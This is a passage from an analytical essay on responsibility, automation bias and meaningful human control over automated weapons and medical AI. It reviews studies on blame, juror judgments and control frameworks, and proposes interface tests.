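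Her other main source, the military psychologist Dave Grossman, argues that resistance to killing falls steadily with distance, from hand-to-hand fighting to bombing. He reports many refusals at close range and virtually none at long range. Much of his wider case rests on S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15 to 25% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had collected the data to support this. Close-range and long-range killing also differ in more than distance, since a bomber crew works as a team under orders and a soldier with a bayonet may hold back out of fear for his own life.

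Operators can also be physically far from a target without being psychologically distant from it. Drone crews may be thousands of miles away but watch the same person on video for days, and a 2013 study of US Air Force pilots found similar rates of mental health diagnoses among those who flew drones and those who flew crewed aircraft, after adjusting for other differences. For a designer, it matters more that distance is separate from the level of automation. A pilot may fly a drone entirely by hand from another continent, while a highly automated infusion pump is beside the patient's bed. Lowering the level of automation wouldn't remove the part of the buffer that comes from distance, though showing the operator more of the consequences might.

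### Treating the machine as an agent

The level of automation matters more for whether people see the machine as an agent. Cummings cites research suggesting that they do when a system acts by itself but gives its operator little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about their flight software. On the ten-level scale, this is a risk mainly at levels 8 and 9.

In an early study of the question, *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students about two invented computer errors, one that gave a cancer patient too much radiation and one that rejected a qualified job applicant. Of the students, 79% thought computers could make decisions, 45% thought they could have intentions, and about a fifth consistently blamed the computer for the error. Blame didn't differ significantly between fully automatic systems, systems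 with a low-ranking operator such as a hospital orderly, and systems with an expert in charge. With so few students, though, the interviews could easily have missed a difference.

The students' reasons suggest that when they blamed the computer, many of them meant little more than that it had helped cause the harm. This accounted for 96% of their reasons for blaming it. When they blamed people, 80% of their reasons were that someone had fallen short of a reasonable standard.

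In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether narrowing operators' options changes how responsible they feel. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

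Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had known less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't differ either, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

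Leaving participants two actions resembles level 3 on the ten-level scale, and leaving them one resembles control by consent. The feeling of responsibility therefore seems to fall when the last real choice disappears, rather than gradually as the list gets shorter. Participants could always reject everything but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it wouldn't have saved the drone. Decisions also became more accurate only in the group with one action, the same group in which felt responsibility fell.

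Ordinary control by consent may have a weaker effect, because an operator who refuses a recommendation can often do something else by hand. The participants were also volunteers recruited online, and no real drone crashed. But feeling responsible can be a poor guide to blame. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the final situation, so participants with several options felt more responsible without being more blameworthy.

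MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes experiments on apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Observers held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed, but a human adviser's involvement had about the same effect. Some of what looks like an effect of using AI may therefore come from sharing the decision with anyone, human or machine.

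### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that automation can leave nobody who can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. On his account, we hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. If it causes harm, it seems unfair to blame either of them.

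Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon aren't responsible for its choices if they warned its users that it might attack the wrong targets.
3. The commander isn't responsible for those choices, because the commander doesn't control them.
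4. The weapon isn't responsible, because punishing it would mean nothing.
5. Therefore nobody can use such a weapon justly.

Critics mostly attack the second and third steps. A commander who knows that a weapon hits the wrong vehicle once in 500 attacks can't predict which attack will go wrong, but can decide whether the risk is acceptable. Doctors are in the same position when they prescribe a drug that occasionally causes a fatal reaction. If nobody measured the error rate, whoever put the untested weapon into service is to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society can set a tolerable failure rate for weapons, as it does for bridges. Someone is at fault if the weapon fails more often than that, but a death within the limit may be nobody's fault, as when an unexpected wind carries a shell off course.

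Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that technology creates such a gap, arguing that people have several ways of holding one another responsible and can adapt them. John Danaher accepts that gaps exist but thinks some are welcome. When every option is terrible, as when doctors have too few ventilators, leaving part of the choice to a machine may spare people guilt they don't deserve. This is almost the opposite of Cummings's view of APACHE. Danaher's argument is more convincing about the doctor's feelings than about the family's right to an explanation, which a hospital still has to provide.

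The critics are right that a person can be blameworthy for accepting a risk without being able to predict the particular death, so there are fewer gaps in responsibility than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. In practice, though, responsibility may still be spread among dozens of programmers, testers, buyers and commanders, each of whom acted reasonably on what they had been told. An organisation can at least make one person answerable in advance, even if nobody turns out to be blameworthy.

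### The moral crumple zone

The opposite failure is to blame an operator who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had not solved a recurring problem with clogged filters. Early news reports nevertheless focused on human error.

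In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so steeply that the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. The aircraft crashed within about four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. Elish points out that under certification rules an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself is the problem, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

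The operators in both cases bore some blame, and Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information and time to recover. The safety driver in her third case, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, also bore some blame. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and its built-in emergency braking was off, but the driver may have been watching a television programme. Such cases are unjust because of how the blame is divided. In the Uber case, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no charges against the company.

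Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common it is, and she studied public perceptions more than legal liability. She also gives a medical counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine. In the 1980s a software error in the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, while its screen suggested to technicians that no dose had been delivered. The accidents became widely known only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news before anyone has studied the machine.

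### How control by veto can produce either failure

Suppose a missile battery is under control by veto, so it fires unless its operator stops the launch within ten seconds. The software labels an airliner as a missile. The operator sees only the label and lets the countdown run out, so the battery fires. American Patriot crews had the same ten-second limit in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft.

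One inquiry might conclude that nobody was at fault, because the operator did nothing, the commander used an approved setting, and the manufacturer met its specification. Another might find from the battery's records that the operator had the authority to prevent the launch and didn't use it. The facts are the same in both cases, but the first finding leaves a responsibility gap and the second makes the operator a moral crumple zone. Neither inquiry has asked whether anyone could have discovered the mistake with only a label and ten seconds.

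Switching to consent would make it easier to find out who approved the launch, but it would not change the ten seconds or the label. An operator who approved the launch on the same evidence would be even easier to blame.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias, which helps in judging the operator. They associate never looking at the contrary evidence with negligence, and overriding that evidence with failing to use one's own judgement when one had a duty to. If there was no time to look, they attribute the fault to how others used the system.

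### Whether accountability makes people check more

Making people accountable might also prevent some errors. In their 2000 experiment with simulated flights, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

With professional pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that telling them they would be accountable had no significant effect. Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that one more instruction adds little. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same association among students. This doesn't show that feeling accountable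 caused the checking, because conscientious people may be more likely to do both.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat task with a decision aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared when students were held accountable. There is therefore some evidence that accountability helps students, but very little that it helps the professionals who would use a weapon or a drug pump.

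Cummings also recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to put in less effort in groups. Skitka's earlier finding that two-person crews made about as many errors as individuals gives this only weak support. However, a small group does make it easier to determine afterwards who was accountable.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Accountability can also lead people to follow a machine's advice, if others judge them more harshly for rejecting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. The doctor gave either the standard dose or one five times as high, and an AI system had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the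 same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States in 2023 and extended it to Germany. Because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, the researchers included German physicians as well as the public. The table shows the average ratings.

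| Group | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Some legal scholars had expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI. In these experiments, a doctor who rejected such advice and gave the standard dose gained no clear protection. In 2020, American participants even rated that doctor below one who gave the high dose on the AI's recommendation.

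The AI's agreement raised the rating for both doses in every group, though two of the German differences weren't statistically significant. Among Americans, it raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, and by 0.42 points in 2023. An effect that shrank by about two thirds is a weak basis for predicting what a jury would do now, although Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern was the same. The samples came from different recruitment services, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion.

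Radiologists can face much more blame for a missed diagnosis if they disagreed with an AI that found the abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a brain bleed case without AI, 56% sided with the patient. This rose to nearly 75% if an AI had found the bleed and fell to 50% if the AI had missed it too. Only a third sided with the patient when the AI had missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong.

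When the radiologist reads the scan can also affect whether jurors find fault. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers, with 282 mock jurors and another missed brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but in the second had clearly formed an independent opinion.

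These participants read short summaries without hearing expert witnesses or talking to other jurors, and most real malpractice cases settle before trial. But even the possibility of a penalty can influence doctors. A radiologist gains little by correctly overruling the AI but may lose a lawsuit by overruling it wrongly. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this encourages radiologists to agree with AI and leads to unnecessary follow-up tests for patients. A hospital that wants doctors to catch the AI's errors should therefore hold them accountable for how they checked its advice, and protect those who had good reasons to disagree.

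### A test for a proposed level

According to Faas and colleagues, moral responsibility for a bad outcome usually requires that a person understood the situation well enough and that their actions helped to cause the outcome. A designer can turn these two conditions into questions to answer before choosing a level, much as the "tracing condition" in theories of meaningful human control looks for a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it:

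1. Which person is supposed to be responsible for this decision?
2. What could that person know, in the time available, about whether the machine is wrong?
3. What could that person do about it?
4. If they could not know enough or do enough, who answers for the decision instead?

For the missile battery under veto, the commander who chose the automatic setting should answer for the decision. The commander could have known about nearby air traffic and could have required consent or closed off part of the sky. The operator on duty can stop a launch but can't find out in ten seconds that the label is wrong, so blaming them for the loss of the airliner would make them a moral crumple zone. If the army withheld the battery's record of misclassifications, the officials who withheld it should answer instead of the commander.

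The result is different for APACHE because a doctor deciding about life support often has hours or days, can examine the patient and talk to the family, and can continue treatment whatever the score is. That doctor can't pass the decision on to the computer. If the hospital leaves each doctor only a few minutes per patient, the managers who set the workload have to answer for it too. If nobody with the power to change the system is willing to be named in answer to the fourth question, the hospital or army should not use it at that level of automation.

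## Turning meaningful human control into a requirement for the interface

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for what an operator needs in order to do more than press a button. It means that people, not machines, remain in control of decisions of great moral weight and answerable for them. A designer can't build an interface from that definition because it doesn't specify what counts as control. Several writers have proposed conditions for control, and designers can turn some of these into tests.

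### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But the Ministry of Defence wrote in its doctrine that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors was "only a small technical step", and thought this could be legal. Article 36 wanted the government to explain what its promise involved.

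Article 36 proposed three requirements for each individual attack. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person has to start the attack with a positive action, which seems to rule out control by veto. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the result. The group didn't think it was enough for a person to set a mission's limits beforehand.

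Roff and Moyes (2016) added in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that control by consent can also fail. A person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control.

Diplomats found the phrase useful partly because it was vague. Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to agree on a definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, call this "constructive ambiguity". Governments that couldn't agree on which weapons were autonomous could still discuss how much control people should keep. (The United States had its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment".)

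Designers need more detail than the phrase "meaningful human control" gives them. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that people used the phrase for control over a weapon, over its critical functions, or over an individual attack. A crew that can switch off a missile battery at any time controls the weapon, but the battery might still fire at something nobody in the crew has considered. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook says that without further refinement the standard is "useless, and potentially harmful", and proposes assessing time, geography and discernment.

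### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a much more precise theory, which starts from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their actions. On this account, a person controls an action if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons to act differently, and if that process is the person's own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first condition. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the second, because they chose to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result.

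Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions for controlling it. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. "System" here includes the operators and their displays as well as the software. Suppose a commander wants to hold fire whenever children are near the target. Adapting an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, the condition requires two things:

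1. If children were near the target, the system would register them and hold fire.
2. If no children were near the target, the system would not register any, and would not hold fire on their account.

A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new pictures, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. They don't demand perfect responses, and they leave designers to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

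The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of a crash, but was able to decide whether to drink.

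The condition fails if different people hold the two kinds of understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders may accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intended to misuse the weapon.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make an attack right. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon in an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, has meaningful control over it and is clearly to blame.

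### How an approved attack can fail both conditions

Suppose software searches drone video for trucks that carry rockets. It shows the operator a picture of each truck with a label and a confidence score, and a missile launches only if the operator presses "approve". The missile takes 40 seconds to arrive. The commander has ordered the unit not to attack when children are nearby.

The software can't detect children, so the system can respond to them only through the operator, whose picture shows little more than the truck. To measure how much the presence of children changes operators' decisions, a designer could have them judge 100 recorded scenes without children and then the same scenes with children added near the truck. If operators approve 96 attacks in the first set and 90 in the second, the presence of children prevents only six attacks in 100. The system would then barely track the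 commander's reason for holding fire, even though a person approved every attack.

A wider picture might reduce the 90 approvals to 10. Tracking could still fail if a child ran up to the truck while the missile was in the air. The designer could add a way to divert the missile, or the army could use the missile only where children can't reach the target within 40 seconds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept changes to the surroundings as a way of meeting the condition, and suggest, for example, separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists.

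The same interface can also fail the tracing condition. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers know that the software often mistakes trucks carrying pipes for rocket launchers, but think only the army is responsible for attacks. The commander accepts that responsibility, but has seen only a 98% accuracy figure from tests that included no pipes. The operator doesn't know about the problem either. Changing the approval button wouldn't help. The engineers have to tell the commander about the mistake, and the commander has to understand how often such trucks pass through the area.

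Under this theory, designers must choose whether an interface should track the reasons of an operator, a commander or a legislator. A tired operator might want to approve ten targets with one click, and an interface that allowed this would track that reason very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that only relevant reasons count, but people have to decide which reasons are relevant before they can test whether an interface tracks them. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) also identifies an ambiguity that must be resolved before designers can apply the theory.

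### Sharkey's five levels

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey (2018), who chairs an international group of academics concerned with robot weapons, argues that people reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, accepts suggestions and ignores missing evidence. For example, an operator may mistake a man firing a rifle for an enemy without looking around and seeing the wolf that is hunting the man's goats. Stress and hurry easily disrupt deliberate reasoning, so Sharkey judges levels of control by whether they leave room for it.

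| Sharkey's level | Division of work | Nearest on the ten-level scale | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | 2 and 3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
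| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's rejection of control by consent is the most questionable of his verdicts. He relies on an experiment by Cummings with an interface for redirecting missiles in flight. Operators using this kind of control were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. The result shows a serious risk, but not that every such interface is unacceptable. Sharkey also warns that people tend to accept the first target on a ranked list, yet he allows lists if operators have enough time and attention. An operator with an hour, a live view of the area and independent intelligence could examine a single proposed target as carefully as a list.

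The case against veto is stronger. Sharkey argues that letting attacks go ahead unless a person vetoes them undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

Sharkey also lists five conditions for meaningful control, which are more useful to a designer than the verdicts. The operator or commander needs full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes since planning, active mental participation, enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. The truck interface fails at least three of these conditions because it gives a narrow picture and nobody can divert the missile. A designer could fix all three and still use control by consent.

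### Deriving levels from three roles

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels but reject the idea that one level suits every weapon. They begin with three objections to autonomous weapons and derive a role for people from each:

- The weapon may break the law of war, sometimes through errors that a person would easily notice. A person therefore has to prevent its failures from causing unlawful harm.
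- If the weapon does something that would be a war crime for a soldier, it may be impossible to convict anyone. A person therefore has to bear accountability.
- Leaving decisions about life and death to a machine violates human dignity. A person therefore has to make those decisions as a moral agent.

They would write the required level of human control into "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where an army will use it and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level. By default, a person would have to choose the target, as at Sharkey's levels 1 and 2. Lower levels would be acceptable only as exceptions that states have agreed internationally.

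Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest allowing control by consent for known military targets that people selected during planning. They might also allow it in simple surroundings if a person confirms that no civilians are there. Supervision with a power to override could be enough for systems that defend against incoming rockets, like Israel's Iron Dome. They would require more human control over weapons that wait in the air for targets, learn their decision rules from data or work in swarms, because these are harder to predict. They would make no exception that permits attacks at level 5.

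A rule might let a ship's missile battery fire unless the crew overrides it, provided that the battery engages only incoming missiles, the ship is far from civilian traffic, and the software doesn't learn. The designer could make the battery leave that setting automatically when the ship approaches an air route. But the crew would then have to choose each target themselves, perhaps within seconds. States would have to decide in advance whether to accept more risk to the ship or to passing airliners.

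The three roles don't fully explain the exceptions. An operator with four seconds to override a rocket-defence system can do little to prevent a mistake. The exception is made mainly because people are unlikely to be at the target, which doesn't show that the operator has meaningful control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's modified scale also changes level 4 in a way that is easy to miss. Sharkey's level 4 gives the operator a limited time to veto an attack before it starts, while theirs lets the program select and engage targets under a supervisor who can abort. A rule based on their version should specify whether the supervisor can still abort in time to prevent the harm.

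### Whether control can come before the final decision

In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) argues that the debate focuses too much on the operator at the moment of attack. He uses an example from Merel Ekelhof, who studied how air forces choose and attack targets. A fighter pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, under cloud and in heavy rain. Before take-off, specialists supply the coordinates, the aim point, the type of bomb and an estimate of civilian harm. The pilot flies within range of the compound, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot authorises the release. The bomb then steers itself by satellite, and the pilot doesn't need to see the compound.

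The pilot makes the final decision but has little basis for questioning the target. Umbrello thinks the organisation that selected and checked the target has most of the control. He therefore proposes two tiers of control. In operational planning, people set the target, the area and the acceptable harm. In design, engineers make the weapon meet the tracking and tracing conditions. Umbrello argues that if both tiers work, even a fully autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control, because it acts only within limits people have set.

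The main objection is that nobody then examines the last decision, although the situation may have changed since planning. Suppose planners find that an area contains no civilians, and the chance that one arrives is 2% each hour. The chance that the plan is out of date is about 0.3% after ten minutes, 15% after eight hours, and 97% after a week. Umbrello acknowledges that planning may not give enough control when a weapon has to adapt to a changing scene, particularly on the ground.

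Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't have to come at the last moment, but they doubt that following today's planning procedures is enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on the questions a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. These include whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff can switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take control of its software. A general can follow every step of a procedure without understanding these things.

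Ekelhof's pilot could also support the opposite conclusion. If a pilot can't examine an attack before authorising it, perhaps such attacks already have too little human control. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, notes that armies often tolerate weapons they can't stop, such as missiles that can't be guided in flight and mines left unsupervised for long periods. This shows that existing practice doesn't always require a last check, but it doesn't show that the practice is acceptable.

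A last check can also be unreliable. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings points out that people under time pressure in combat tend not to evaluate all the relevant information, and gives the example of two American F-15 pilots who misidentified and shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests making earlier decisions more thorough by adapting advance directives, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Commanders would first work with the weapon in training and simulation, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up slow ones, and then record what they authorise it to do. The comparison is limited because a commander, unlike a patient, is deciding about other people's lives. But a commander who has watched the weapon fail in simulation is much more likely to meet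 the tracing condition than one who has only read a specification.

A designer can partly answer the objection by making each authorisation expire. If the chance of civilians arriving is 2% an hour and the army accepts at most a 1% chance that the plan is out of date, each authorisation should last about 30 minutes. The weapon would then have to stop until someone had checked the area again.

### Surgery and other medical uses

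The idea is less developed in medicine. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, reviewed the literature and found no robust concept of meaningful human control for health. They proposed distinguishing between actions that enable control, exercise it and evaluate it. For a surgical robot, this could mean training the surgeon, letting the surgeon stop the robot, and reviewing afterwards whether the surgeon stopped it when necessary.

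*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to surgery in more detail. Surgeons directly control the movements of most surgical robots, so their responsibility is clear. For more autonomous robots, the right form of control depends on what the robot does, where in the body it works and how it does the task, which are the same three variables as in the rules for weapons.

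A robot that mills bone can follow a plan based on a scan, because bone is rigid. Soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon's approval of a plan goes out of date much sooner. In one experiment, the STAR robot stitched the intestine of an anaesthetised pig, adjusting its plan as the tissue moved, and did better than expert surgeons on several measures. The supervising surgeon could correct the position of its stitches, which gave the surgeon more control than approving the plan once would have.

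Surgeons can take over from many of these robots if something goes wrong. But in microsurgery, a robot might do work too fine for a human hand. A stop button would then let the surgeon prevent further damage but not finish the operation. Ficuciello and colleagues also argue that surgeons may have to give up meaningful control in some emergencies because the robot would do more good without that control. In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) return to this conflict and consider how it affects informed consent and patients' trust in surgeons.

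In medicine, the system should track the patient's reasons, among others. Suppose software recommends the chemotherapy with the best survival rate, but the patient is a violinist who would accept slightly worse odds to avoid numb fingers. If the software can't take this preference into account, the system can respond to it only through the doctor. If the doctor then approves the recommendation without asking the patient, the tracking condition isn't met. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study that applies tracking and tracing to clinical software, includes a related complaint in its full title, "the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road".

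Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, similarly separate what doctors can do for a patient, which AI can help determine, from what they should do. They set five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces automation on clinicians, the system's outputs are traceable and explainable, patients know about its role, and clinicians keep their authority. The requirement to inform the person affected has no real counterpart in weapons. Clinicians may overrule the software, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues consider it a professional failure to reject, without a good reason, a tool that demonstrably reduces errors.

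Omeljančiuk and colleagues also describe a problem that arises when doctor and machine agree. Research by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that clinicians tend to accept an AI's agreement uncritically, leading to "false confirmation" in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions. It also found that explanations from the AI don't meaningfully reduce the problem. The designer therefore has to test cases where the software agrees with a doctor's mistake, as well as cases where it contradicts the doctor.

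### Turning the conditions into tests

| Condition | Where it comes from | A test for the interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system responds to relevant facts | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracking) | Change one fact in recorded cases, such as the presence of children, and count how often the outcome changes |
| The system responds to changed reasons | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracking) | Change the commander's order or the patient's preference and check whether the outcome follows |
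| Someone understands the system | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracing) | Have the responsible person predict where it will fail, and compare the predictions with test results |
| The same person expects to answer for it | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracing) | Ask designers, commanders and operators separately who answers for a particular error, and look for errors that nobody claims |
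| Awareness of the target area | Sharkey | Hide the screen without warning and ask what was there, including things the software hadn't marked |
| Ability to react to changes | Sharkey | Introduce a change after approval and measure how often and how quickly the operator responds |
| Active participation | Sharkey | Insert wrong proposals and count how many the operator refuses |
| Time to deliberate | Sharkey | Compare the time a careful check takes with the time available in the busiest hour |
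| A means of aborting | Sharkey | Find the last moment at which an abort command still prevents the harm |
| Understandable reasons for a proposal | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Check whether seeing the reasons helps operators to tell right proposals from wrong ones |
| Openness towards patients | Omeljančiuk and colleagues | Ask patients what part the software played in their treatment |

These tests need many cases. If operators refuse all 30 wrong proposals in a test, they might still miss nearly 10% in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 refusals without a miss. The cases also have to vary in ways the designers didn't plan for, or the system may pass the way the wolf classifier did.

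Moral agency is the hardest condition to test. An operator may refuse every wrong target by matching shapes, without thinking about the people who would die. The interface can give the operator time and show who is in the area, but a correct refusal doesn't reveal whether the operator made a moral decision. Similarly, a count of correct answers can't show whether a doctor has responded to a patient's fear or suffering. Accepting responsibility is only partly testable, because a commander who accepts it in an interview may deny it after a disaster.

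The tracking tests also depend on moral choices. They can show that operators hold fire in 90 of 100 cases with children present, but not whether 90 is enough or whether the commander should also have considered a nearby water supply. The army or hospital has to decide these things before testing begins. Otherwise the engineers will decide them when they choose which facts to change and what score counts as a pass.

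## Setting the level in weapon control

A crew defending a ship or a base against missiles may have less than a minute to decide, and the target is usually an object with nobody on board. Officers choosing people or buildings to attack often have hours, and their mistakes kill whoever is there. These tasks need different levels of automation. The evidence about them also differs. Official investigators could question the crews and examine the equipment after the worst mistakes in air and missile defence, but much of what is public about AI-assisted targeting comes from anonymous officers whose accounts the armed forces dispute.

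### The airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official American investigation, had recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

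The recordings show an ordinary flight, climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. The crew came to believe it was an attacking F-14 fighter, though one officer said aloud that it might be a commercial aircraft. One operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings contain no such code from the airliner. The operator had left his equipment reading replies from the airfield, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. In the last minute or so, another operator called out falling altitudes while the system showed the aircraft climbing past 12,000 feet.

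The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was directing a gun battle at the same time. The large screens in front of him showed a symbol for each aircraft but not its altitude, which appeared only on a small readout on a separate console. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and recommended showing altitude beside the symbol.

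In a 2006 article, Cummings blames the accident on a badly designed interface that made controllers work out the rate of altitude change. Fogarty's findings support only part of this. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The missing rate also can't fully explain the mistake, because a person can see that an altitude reading is rising without calculating how fast. Cummings also writes that the airliner was climbing away from the ship, but it was getting closer as it climbed, which made the crew's fear more understandable.

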